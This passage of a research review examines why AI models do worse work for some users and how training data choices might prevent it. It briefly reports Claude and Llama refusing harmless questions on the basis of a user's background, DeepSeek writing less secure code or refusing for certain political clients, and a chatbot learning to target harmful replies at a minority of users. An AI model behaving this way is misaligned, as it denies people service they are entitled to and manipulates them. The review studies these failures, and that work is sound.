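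The descriptions influenced the text around the code. About two-thirds of Gemini's outputs contained a greeting such as "Hola", and a third contained a passage in the developer's native language. The descriptions may also have made Gemini's code harder to maintain. On an automatic index of maintainability, its programs scored 75.6 with no description and 65.8 when the user was described as a junior Spanish woman, and they scored lower for junior developers in general. Longer programs tend to score lower on this index, so Gupta and colleagues warn that added comments could explain part of the drop. GPT-OSS showed no such difference.

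The prompt probably made these effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. Before the main test, the researchers tried five ways of describing the developer and, to make any effect easier to observe, chose the one that most often led the model to mention the developer's background. A description that a real coding tool adds unobtrusively to the context might have less influence.

A subtler cue had no detectable effect on whether code worked. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the style of a request for code. Some versions used stereotypically male wording that emphasised performance and efficiency, while others used stereotypically female wording that emphasised clarity and collaboration. Some also gave the user's name as Jack or Sarah. Across five short programming tasks, the code produced for each version passed between 54% and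 57% of the tests, and the differences could be due to chance. The stereotypically female requests led to longer code that scored higher for maintainability but lower for style.

Janzen and colleagues also asked 59 people to solve coding tasks with a model of their choice. Men's and women's code passed the tests equally often, but when other models reviewed it, they approved women's code 70.6% of the time and men's 62.9%. Grading can therefore introduce a gap even if there is none in the work, which is a particular concern for studies that use a model as a judge. The researchers call their work a pilot, and its samples were small.

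### DeepSeek and politically sensitive clients

The most widely reported test of this kind varied the client that the code was for. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike describes its test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the instructions that preceded them. Some versions named a type of client, such as a financial institution, and some added a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. The company ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 responses. Another model scored each response for security flaws. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against 85 responses that a person had scored by hand.

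DeepSeek's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt named no client, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company that ran the tests says that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after planning the task in detail in its reasoning.

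Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber security, suspects that the company picked an extreme example (*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, 2025). He points out that it published the rate for this one combination but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet, and he assumes that those rates were less striking.

A rough calculation supports his concern. Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses. Even if the client made no difference, the highest of 120 results would probably reach about 25% by luck. A rate of 27.2% is somewhat above that, but it is weak evidence if it was the highest of the 120.

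The comparison also changes both the type of client and its location. An industrial control system is an unusual client, so some of the increase might have appeared without any mention of Tibet. The company could settle this by publishing the rate for an industrial control system with no location given.

A second example has a similar problem. DeepSeek built a web app for a Uyghur community that left its administration page open to anyone, and repeated attempts always had severe flaws. CrowdStrike reports that a football fan club's website had milder flaws, but the request for the Uyghur app was longer and contained many of the triggers at once, so the two requests differed in more than the description of the user. The refusals are stronger evidence. DeepSeek refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which is far too many to be chance, while CrowdStrike says Western models almost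 always wrote the code.

### From written descriptions to real users

In all of these tests, researchers either wrote a description of the user or altered the model's internal state. Real users more often reveal who they are by how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came closer to this by placing each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before a new question, so that the question seemed to come from the same person. They asked about medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who was asking.

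Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered differently for different groups. Llama 3 gave different answers to Black and White users with the same symptoms on just under half of the medical questions. Overall, it was more likely to recommend that Black users seek medical help. The models also suggested higher salaries for women than for men with the same qualifications, and lower ones for applicants who weren't White.

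We can't infer a gap in ability between groups from these figures, because the researchers measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. They also counted any statistically significant shift in the model's probabilities, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny shift can be significant. For medicine and law, they chose the questions each model was least certain about, where its answers were easiest to change. The conversations may have differed in subject as well as style, so a model might have been reacting to what people talked about.

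*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of indicating a user's race or gender: first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels. Different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about whether a model was biased. A company that tests its agent by changing the name on the account therefore can't assume that the result also holds for dialect.

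Everyday writing may also be a weak cue to who the user is. When Janzen and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from real coding requests, it was right only about 60% of the time. A model can't treat users differently by gender if it can't detect their gender, though education or fluency in English may be easier to detect.

The effect on real users also depends on how often the model sees the cue. Suppose a description lowers accuracy by 25 points, as one did for Claude, but only 1% of the people it fits mention those details. The group would lose a quarter of a point on average. If the service stored the description and attached it to every conversation, the average loss would be 25 points. Outside researchers usually don't know how many users reveal such details or how often a product passes them to the model.

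The cause is also unknown. For example, a paired test could show the same refusals whether Claude 3 Opus learned from poor help given to similar people in its training data or was later trained to avoid confusing or misleading a user.

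## Competing explanations for the gaps seen in deployed models

A paired test can show that a model does worse work for some users, but not why. At least seven explanations fit some of the results so far, and more than one could be true of the same model. The explanations call for different fixes. If the model copied trainees' work, the developer has to change the traces, but if it learned to be overcautious with some users, better traces may not help.

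### Copying weaker work

The mixture formula suggests one explanation. People who write in broken English or mention leaving school early may have received worse answers on forums and help desks, and a model trained on those exchanges would reproduce the difference. Its wrong answers should then resemble the ones people gave. The benchmark that Perez and colleagues used, *TruthfulQA* (2021), is well suited to detecting this. *TruthfulQA* reported that the best model of its day gave false but informative answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for people, and that such answers often repeated popular misconceptions.

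A model might also copy the writing of the person asking. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real writing requests in Chinese, had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, and gave samples of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Requests with weaker organisation and vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses, though the replies did not copy spelling mistakes. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality on a five-point scale, compared with 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

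Either kind of copying would produce this pattern. Some of the loss may also come from missing information, because one of the five aspects of fluency was how fully the request developed its ideas. Another model rated the quality of the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human raters.

Refusals are harder to explain as copying, since few people on a help forum would decline to answer a science question because the asker came from a village.

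### Training on another model's outputs

A gap could arise even if all the recorded work was good. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is known as off-model fine-tuning. A 2026 study found that this can damage the model being trained. The researchers trained several models on another model's replies to everyday chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The trained models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some became much worse at difficult maths problems, which require long reasoning.

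The researchers tentatively conclude that the training pushed the students into a style of reasoning they weren't used to. Copying a weak teacher can't be the whole cause, because Qwen models also got worse after learning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The unfamiliarity of the teacher's text doesn't explain much either, because training on lists of numbers did much less harm than training on chat replies, even though the lists were harder for the students to predict.

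The damage was also easy to undo. A little training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its maths score. It also helped to start the student's answer with a passage it had written before the training. Qwen3 models lost less if they learned only from the teacher's final answers, with their own reasoning switched off, and then reasoned as usual in the test. The researchers consider each result weak evidence on its own but find them convincing together.

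In one experiment directly relevant to identity cues, they trained students on an even mix of the student's own outputs and the teacher's, with a different mode label in the system prompt for each. The students did badly at maths under the teacher's label but not under their own. This separation did not hold for Llama 70B when the researchers updated all of its weights instead of training a small add-on.

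A customer's name could act like a mode label. Suppose a company uses another developer's model to answer its free users and its own model to answer its paying users. If it then trains its own model further on both sets of conversations, that model might reason badly for free users, even if the other developer's model had served them well. If this explains the gaps, they should be largest on tasks that need long reasoning and small on multiple-choice questions. That fits poorly with Claude 3 Opus, whose largest gap was on multiple-choice science questions.

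### Ratings, caution and political values

Developers usually follow imitation with preference training, which rewards the answers that people rate highly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic favour answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model learns to give less educated users less accurate answers. This creates a gap only if the ratings depend on who is asking. If contractors rated answers without regard to the user, their mistakes would make the model worse for everyone. Ratings from users are a likelier source of the gap, because users rate the answers to their own questions.

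*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained on feedback from simulated users. Only a small fraction of these users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and gave them harmful replies, while behaving normally with everyone else. The experiment measured harmful behaviour rather than mistakes, but it shows that ratings can teach a model to treat a minority of users differently.

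If ratings are the cause, the model's errors should agree with what the user believes, and the gap should be absent before preference training. The Llama-2 experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because that model deferred more often to users it took to be educated. Copying could explain the result more easily, if educated people in the training conversations were usually right.

Caution training teaches a model to refuse or hedge when an answer might do harm. This could create a gap between users if words about identity trigger refusals. For example, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes Llama-3-8B refusing to respond to a harmless remark about the writer's Jewish heritage. Caution training could also create a gap if the model treats a particular user as likely to be misled. Claude told one user that a question's terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from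 a small village, and that it did not want to guess and mislead them.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stating an identity with implying one through dialect. They gave two open-weight models 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said he was Black, Singaporean or White. In others he stated no identity, but the instruction was in African American English or Singlish. Saying that the user was Black increased refusals, while dialect reduced them almost to zero. Caution training that reacts to identity words would produce this pattern. Copying would not obviously produce it, because dialect is also a clue to who is asking. But the dialect versions were also chattier, which may have made the models more willing to answer.

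CrowdStrike offers a different explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that this training gave the model bad associations with names such as Falun Gong, and that these associations also affected its code. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that a cue in the prompt can bring out such behaviour. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

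If the guess is right, the model should also behave badly when the same names appear in tasks unrelated to code. CrowdStrike also tested clients "run by the Islamic State" but did not publish a separate rate for them. If that rate were high too, the problem would probably extend beyond Chinese politics to any name with bad associations.

CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's responses. If the pattern is real, the smaller model may have learned it by imitating R1, whatever caused it in R1 itself. The correct explanation could therefore differ between the two models.

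### Simplified answers and irrelevant text

A model may simplify its answers for novices and leave out something they need. Simplifying is a reasonable aim. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, argue that technical detail can overwhelm novices, and people seem to like answers matched to their knowledge. When 40 students rated chatbot answers in *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), adapting the answers to each student's stated expertise raised the average rating from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. These ratings measure satisfaction, not accuracy, so a model trained on them could learn to simplify even when that makes its answers worse.

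If this explanation is right, models should leave out information more often than they state falsehoods, and asking for the full answer should remove most of the gap. This fits the short answers that left out safety warnings in Cahyono's test. It can't easily explain wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, because a model that only has to choose a letter has nothing to simplify.

Simplifying answers for novices also requires the model to identify them. Cao and Huang asked GPT-4o five times per question to judge a user's expertise from that question alone. With a simple prompt, it answered "unknown" 28% of the time on one set of questions and 83% on another, and its judgments often changed between runs. Simplification should therefore be most consistent when a profile or biography states the user's expertise.

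Perhaps any irrelevant text disturbs the answer, whatever it says about the user. Vaugrante and colleagues also tested additions that didn't describe the user. Emotional appeals, such as telling the model that the task mattered to the user's career, changed accuracy by about 1% on average, which could be chance. Repeating the question significantly helped the two Llama 3 models but not the others. Text that adds no information can therefore change a model's score, though usually not by much. This doesn't easily explain why Claude scored 25 points lower for a less educated Iranian than for a highly educated one, since both biographies were irrelevant to the questions.

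### Gemini's loss and GPT-OSS's gain

No single explanation fits the results of the coding test by Gupta and colleagues well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower with each of the 18 descriptions of the developer than with no description, while GPT-OSS-120B scored higher with each of them.

If the models were copying the work typical of each kind of developer, a senior developer should get better code than an unknown one. But Gemini wrote worse code for both senior and junior developers than for unknown ones. Simplification could explain why its code for juniors was harder to maintain, since extra explanation and branching can lower that score, but not why seniors also got worse code. Bad associations seem unlikely, because an automatic scan found only 40 security problems, all minor, in about 20,000 Gemini programs. Irrelevant text could explain Gemini's worse code, but GPT-OSS would then have to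 respond to the same text in the opposite way.

The models look more alike if we compare the described developers with one another. On average, GPT-OSS solved 41.5% of the problems for seniors and 40.9% for juniors, a difference in the same direction as Gemini's. Both models solved the fewest problems for the same junior, non-binary Indian developer, though with GPT-OSS the next-lowest developer was only one problem ahead. GPT-OSS also ran out of space on about six more problems for juniors than for seniors, which could explain most of its small difference.

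Adding any description may therefore change how each model reasons and how often GPT-OSS finishes, with the stated experience making a further difference of a point or less. A neutral description of the same length would test this. If it lowered Gemini's score and raised GPT-OSS's by about as much as the real descriptions did, most of the loss and the gain would be unrelated to who the developer was.

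### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. A neutral description has the same length but gives no clue to the user's group or skill. Shuffling means swapping the identity cues among the traces used for imitation, then retraining the model.

| Explanation | When the gap appears | Neutral description | Gap with refusals set aside | Gap after shuffling |
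|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weaker work | Pretraining or later imitation | No effect | Remains | Closes |
| Another model's outputs | Later imitation | No effect | Remains | Closes |
| Less expert raters | Preference training | No effect | Remains | Remains |
| Caution | Safety training | No effect | Mostly closes | Remains |
| Political or social values | Training on values | No effect | Remains | Remains |
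| Simplifying for novices | Usually after pretraining | No effect | Remains | Remains |
| Irrelevant text | Any stage | Same effect as other descriptions | No group gap | No group gap |

**Comparing stages of training.** To find which stage of training caused a gap, researchers need to test the model after each stage, not just compare the released version with the base model, which has had only pretraining. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average over the later stages of training, and that imitation contributed more to the fall than preference training did. Researchers who compared only the first and last models could have blamed the raters.

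Base models are also hard to test. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well base and released versions of the same models predict the views of different groups. The released versions had larger consistent errors but varied much less from one answer to the next. One base model gave usable answers to only 19 of 120 questions. A tester may therefore need many more samples from a base model to detect the same gap.

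In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten open model families after every stage of training. They measured how closely the replies matched the user's variety of English, not whether the replies were correct. A 7-billion-parameter base model partly matched British spelling but hardly matched African American English at all. After preference training, it answered nearly everyone in standard English.

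Those uniform replies hid a difference in the training itself. In all ten families, after adjustment for how likely each reply already was, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish. Kou and colleagues found this by measuring how much each stage changed the probability of two replies with the same content. The same method could be applied to skill. Let r(customer, patch) be the average change, per token, in the log probability of a patch after one stage of training. Then calculate

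B = [r(Farrow, good) − r(Farrow, poor)] − [r(Northgate, good) − r(Northgate, poor)]

A negative B means this stage favoured good patches less for Farrow than for Northgate. A developer could detect this even if the agent's finished patches looked equally good for both.

**Scoring refusals separately.** The share of questions a model answers correctly is

share correct = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when it answers

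Claude's score on science questions fell from 95.6% with no biography to 69.3% when the biography described a less educated Iranian. Refusals alone would explain that drop only if Claude had refused nearly 30% of the questions. It refused about 11% on average for less educated foreign users across both question sets, so most of the drop probably came from wrong answers. Caution can explain only part of this gap, unless it also made Claude choose wrong answers on purpose.

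The wording of a refusal can help identify what triggered it. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was asked to answer a survey about abortion while playing various women, and it refused more often for young, less educated and non-White women. Some refusals referred to a minor, which suggests that a safety rule about age triggered them. However, because the model was playing these women, the result doesn't show how it would respond to them if they were its users.

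### Retraining with the cue shuffled

The most direct test of copying is to compare an agent trained on the original tickets with one trained on the same tickets with the customers' names shuffled. Under the assumptions of the ticket example, the first agent should show a gap of 32 points and the second should show none. If both showed the same gap, something else would be causing it, perhaps an earlier stage of training.

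The developer should swap customer names only between tickets about the same kind of bug, and change every mention of the customer, including in email domains and file paths. Swapping names breaks useful links, such as the one between Farrow and its old database, so the test bugs shouldn't depend on those links.

Shuffling can't distinguish poor work from another model's unfamiliar style, because it separates both from the customer's name. To tell them apart, the developer could give the first agent a little extra training on replies it wrote before it was trained on the tickets. If that closed the gap, style would be the more likely cause. The extra training could also weaken the trainees' habits, so the replies should be unrelated to debugging.

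No study appears to have traced a deployed agent's performance gap between user groups to the quality of its training traces. The nearest precedent is another experiment by Kou and colleagues, who repeated a small open model's preference training with added pairs of replies that rewarded matching the user's dialect. They trained control models with the same number of added pairs in standard English.

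The added pairs had no detectable effect at 0.8% of the data, about the natural share of dialect prompts, or at 14%. At 33%, the model matched dialects more in all four training runs, but the increase ranged from 0.023 to 0.090 on a scale where 1 means matching the user fully. A shuffled-name experiment with too few tickets could therefore miss a real effect, and a single run could give a misleading estimate of its size.

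## Preventing the gap in training: filtering, ranking, labelling and removing cues

A developer who controls the training data can act before anyone has measured a gap. In the mixture formula, the gap equals the difference in expert share between two groups multiplied by the difference in skill between experts and novices. Discarding weak work or labelling it as weak reduces the effect of the skill difference. Changing which names appear on which traces reduces the difference in expert share. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must know about each trace, and company logs often omit the most useful facts.

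### Keeping only successful traces

**Filtering** means keeping, dropping or weighting traces according to an estimate of their quality. The usual filter for language agents keeps a trace only if the attempt succeeded. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) estimates that developers who do this discard 60–75% of the traces they collect.

This filter does little to narrow the gap between groups. Suppose again that experts succeed on 90% of tasks and novices on 40%, and that experts did 80% of the work for group A and 20% for group B. Out of every 100 traces for group A, the filter keeps 72 by experts (80 × 0.9) and 8 by novices (20 × 0.4). For group B, it keeps 18 by experts and 32 by novices. Experts therefore produced 90% of the kept traces for group A and 36% for group B, so the difference in expert share falls only from 60 percentage points to 54.

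How much of the gap remains after filtering depends on why the novices sometimes succeeded. If they used an expert's method when they succeeded, copying them is as good as copying an expert, and the gap closes. If they used their usual method and it happened to work, an agent that copies it will fail on new tasks as often as novices do. It would then succeed 85% of the time for group A and 58% for group B, a gap of 27 points instead of 30. For example, patching the line named in the error message sometimes fixes the bug, and a filter that checks only results keeps the traces where it did.

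The developer could drop all the novices' traces. Every remaining trace would then be expert work, but group B would have only 20 traces for every 80 of group A's. Having less data does little harm if both groups bring the same tasks, because the agent can learn a method from group A's traces and use it for group B. It matters more if group B has needs of its own. For example, only a handful of expert traces might involve Farrow's old database, and counting each one four times would add no new examples.

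A filter can also check the method. Suppose, as before, that experts begin by reproducing the bug 90% of the time and novices 10% of the time, whether or not they succeed. The table compares several choices, assuming that the agent copies each type's methods in proportion to that type's share of the data, and that each method works as often on new tasks as it did in the logs.

| Traces used for training | Expert share (A / B) | Success on new tasks (A / B) | Traces left per 100 (A / B) |
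|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% / 20% | 80% / 50% | 100 / 100 |
| Successful | 90% / 36% | 85% / 58% | 80 / 50 |
| Successful, and reproduce the bug first | 99% / 84% | 89% / 82% | 66 / 19 |
| By experts | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% | 80 / 20 |
| All, with group B reweighted to 80% expert | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 100 / 100 |

Reweighting counts each of group B's expert traces four times and each of its novice traces a quarter of a time. This closes the gap without discarding any traces, but a few expert traces then carry most of the weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, group B's 100 traces provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones.

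### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Dropping or reweighting novices' work requires knowing who the novices are. Company logs usually record who handled each ticket, even if nobody has graded the staff. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate skill from such logs alone. Its method, ILEED, estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation while learning the policy that the most skilled demonstrators seem to follow.

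The skill of demonstrator i in situation s is

ρ(s, i) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

Here f(s) is a list of numbers for the abilities that the situation calls for, ωᵢ is a list for how good the demonstrator is at each of them, and σ converts their product into a number between 0 and 1. The probability that this demonstrator takes action a is then

P(a | s, i) = ρ(s, i) × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ(s, i)) / |A|

where π is the policy to be learned and |A| is the number of possible actions. A demonstrator with a skill of 1 follows π exactly, and one with a skill of 0 acts at random. For robot movements, which vary continuously, low skill instead widens the spread around the best movement. Training adjusts f, ω and π together to minimise the average of −log P(a | s, i) over all the recorded actions. In use, the developer runs π alone.

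An unusual action therefore counts for more if a skilled demonstrator took it. Suppose there are ten possible actions and π currently gives one of them a probability of 5%. If a demonstrator with a skill of 0.9 takes that action, the formula gives an 82% probability that it came from π rather than random error. For a demonstrator with a skill of 0.1, that probability is only 5%, so the skilled demonstrator's action changes the policy about 16 times as much.

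Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. One of its ten simulated demonstrators followed a good policy 99% of the time, and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for plain imitation. But it also did better than plain imitation when all ten demonstrators were competent (0.94 against 0.63), so telling good demonstrators from bad ones doesn't explain all of its advantage.

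The results with human demonstrators were closer. Six people of differing skill operated a robot arm that had to place a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and the best ordinary imitator 61.6%. With all 300 demonstrations, both reached 78.0%. The ordinary imitator reached 66.0% when it learned only from the 100 demonstrations by the two best operators, so adding the 200 weaker ones raised its success rate by 12 percentage points. If the data set is small, training only on the experts' demonstrations can make the model worse.

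ILEED's skill estimates can also be useful by themselves. In chess endgames, its estimates for five bands of players rose in the same order as their ratings, though only from 0.921 to 0.933. Letting skill vary with the situation helped in just one of the four experiments. In that experiment, the agent had to do three tasks in a row, and each of the three demonstrators was expert at one of them. ILEED scored 0.70 when the demonstrators acted almost at random on the other two tasks, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were expert at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94.

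On ticket logs, ILEED could in principle close the gap without anyone grading the engineers. Once the formula accounts for who did the work, the customer's name adds nothing to the prediction, so using it in π does not lower the loss. However, the theory assumes that every demonstrator sometimes faces every situation. If trainees handled all of Farrow's tickets and none of Northgate's, training could fit the logs equally well by treating trainees as experts and quick patches as the right way to handle Farrow's tickets.

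The formula also assumes that mistakes are random, but the trainees share a habit. When there are many possible actions, random errors are unlikely to produce dozens of similar patches. The formula then fits the data best by rating everyone as highly skilled and averaging their methods, as plain imitation does. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor work is simple and suggest extending it beyond random error.

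### Learning a reward from ranked traces

It is often easier to judge which of two attempts was better than to grade a worker. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. A network assigns a reward r(s) to each situation, and R is the total over a trace. Training minimises

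loss = −Σ log [exp R(better) / (exp R(better) + exp R(worse))]

where the sum is over pairs of ranked traces. The loss is low when the better trace in each pair has the higher total. An agent then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise this reward. Because it isn't copying anyone, it can surpass all of the demonstrators.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers ranked 12 demonstrations played by partly trained agents. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored zero. In Q*bert, it scored over 32,000 by repeating a trick that none of the demonstrations contained, even though its learned reward tracked the real score poorly. A high score therefore does not prove that the learned reward captured what the demonstrators were trying to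 do.

The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari play-throughs, they ordered 63–88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Later work made rankings easier to obtain and gave them more uses. D-REX, summarised in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), clones the demonstrator's behaviour and adds noise to the clone to produce ranked attempts automatically. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from rankings of some of the traces in an existing data set, then uses it to score the whole set. For language agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) proposes training reward models on pairs of complete tool-using traces, and lists selecting training data as one use of these models.

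A learned reward can depend on irrelevant inputs, just as an imitator can. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on over 52,000 comparisons each. In a feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward ranked pairs of held-out attempts correctly 97.6% of the time, but it also rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the figures were 1% and 97%. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as causal confusion in reward learning.

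Customer names could cause the same problem. If the pairs mix Northgate's traces with Farrow's, Northgate's usually win, so the name helps to predict the winner. In the simplest case, the reward model adds a fixed bonus for Northgate. This wouldn't affect an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because the bonus for a given ticket is the same whatever patch the agent writes. But a filter that used this reward would keep too few of Farrow's traces. Comparing only traces for the same customer solves this, since both get the same bonus and it cancels out. If the people doing the ranking accept quick patches from Farrow's engineers but not from Northgate's, the reward model will learn that double standard even from pairs within each customer. The developer should therefore hide the customer's name from the rankers as well as from the reward model.

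### Choosing traces that teach well

A good filter also depends on what makes a trace useful to a student. Yang and colleagues found that the teacher with the lowest test score trained the best students. To investigate why, they measured the share of each teacher's actions that came after a look at the same file or directory earlier in the trace, such as reading a script before running it. This share was 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

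To separate the effect of this habit from that of the teacher's identity, they had DeepSeek attempt the same hard tasks several times and sorted its successful attempts by their share of such checks. A student trained on 1,100 attempts with a high share scored 14.6%, compared with 11.8% for a low share and 13.8% for a random selection. In another test, they stopped scoring a student on the turns where the teacher made these checks, and its result fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Ignoring the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%.

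Students trained on DeepSeek's longest successful attempts did slightly worse than those trained on its shortest ones. Choosing careful traces over random ones helped by less than one point, so this measure is not a substitute for good data. The measure is still attractive for company logs because the developer can calculate it from the commands alone, without knowing who did the work or for whom.

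### Having a teacher take over

The methods so far select from existing traces, but a developer can also have a stronger model, the teacher, produce new ones. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a small student model first trains on the teacher's complete traces. It then attempts tasks itself, and at a random point the teacher takes over for a few turns. The student trains on those turns, with its own earlier work as context. On command-line tasks, a student also trained on three-turn continuations scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained only on complete traces, and the teacher cost 83% less. On HotpotQA, which requires searching for several facts to answer a question, two-turn continuations raised the score by 0.5 points and cut the teacher's cost by 20%.

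Filtering the teacher's continuations for success made no clear difference. When the researchers let the teacher finish each task and kept only the successful continuations, accuracy fell by 0.25 points on HotpotQA and rose by 1.2 points in a simulated household. Either change could be due to chance. The ICML 2026 version of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports that short unfiltered continuations matched or exceeded the filtered alternatives on HotpotQA. However, one capable teacher wrote all the continuations for each benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a trainee's failed work is harmless.

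The researchers also tried having the teacher continue only the student's failed attempts. This reduced the teacher's cost by 30–42%, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.5 points when the student learned from the full continuations. This method could also help close a gap between groups, because more of the new expert work would go to the group that gets worse service. If an agent succeeds on 80% of group A's tasks and 50% of group B's, the teacher would work on 20 of every 100 tasks for group A and 50 of every 100 for group B.

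Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, train the student to predict what the teacher would do at every turn, including turns the student takes itself. Either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to take each turn, and the teacher's share falls as training goes on. They trained on 2,338 software tasks and tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best of the other training methods they compared. For a student half that size, the advantage was 3.9 percentage points.

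These methods address the false inference that an agent can draw from its own mistakes. In ordinary logs, a careless first step suggests a trainee, and more careless work usually follows. When a teacher takes over from the student, the training data contains careless starts followed by careful recoveries, so a bad start no longer predicts bad work. The teacher must also work equally well for every customer, or the student will learn a new gap from the teacher. The developer can make equal treatment more likely by hiding the customer's name from the teacher while leaving it in the student's input.

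### Giving failed runs a new goal

An agent's failed run may be a good answer to a different request. In Ding's example, an agent looking for an affordable supplier compares seven correctly, but the one it finds is priced just above the limit. Ding's method lists what a failed run did achieve, then uses one language model to write a request that the run satisfies and another to check the match. It discards runs with serious reasoning errors.

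Ding applied this to 3,000 failed web-browsing runs and accepted new requests for 71.5% of them. Human raters judged 97.1% of the new requests correct. On unseen web tasks, models trained with the relabelled runs scored 7.6 to 8.7 points higher than models trained only on successful runs. Models trained on the same failed runs with their original requests scored 12 to 13 points lower, so the gain did not come from the extra data alone.

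Relabelling would recover more data for group B, because the success filter discards half of its traces and only a fifth of group A's. But novices produced 96% of group B's failed traces. If the developer relabelled 71.5% of the failures in each group and added them to the successes, the expert share of group B's data would fall from 36% to 23%, almost back to the original 20%. Discarding runs with serious errors might reduce this effect. The relabelled traces correctly answer their new, easier requests, but most still show a novice's methods. Relabelling involves writing a new request, so the developer could at least leave out the customer's name.

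### Keeping weak work under a quality label

A developer can keep weak work instead of discarding it, label its quality, and ask for high quality when the model is used, as OpenChat did with its two templates. *RvS* (2021) describes a family of such methods, in which a model learns to predict the action from the situation and an outcome. The outcome can be a goal that the demonstrator reached or the average reward over the remaining steps. After training, someone supplies the outcome they want.

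*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to write a return-conditioned policy, one that conditions on total reward, as a reweighted copy of the recorded behaviour. If the outcome is simply success or failure, and the input includes an identity cue c, this becomes

P(a | x, c, success) = P(a | x, c) × P(success | x, a) / P(success | x, c)

The right-hand side is the distribution of actions among the successful traces. A perfectly trained model that receives the label "success" therefore behaves like one trained on successful traces alone, and experts still make up only 36% of what it imitates for group B. But with the label, the model can also learn from the failed traces, for example what a file contains or how a tool responds. A label for the demonstrator's skill works better, because P(a | x, c, expert) = p_expert(a | x), which does not depend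 on the cue c.

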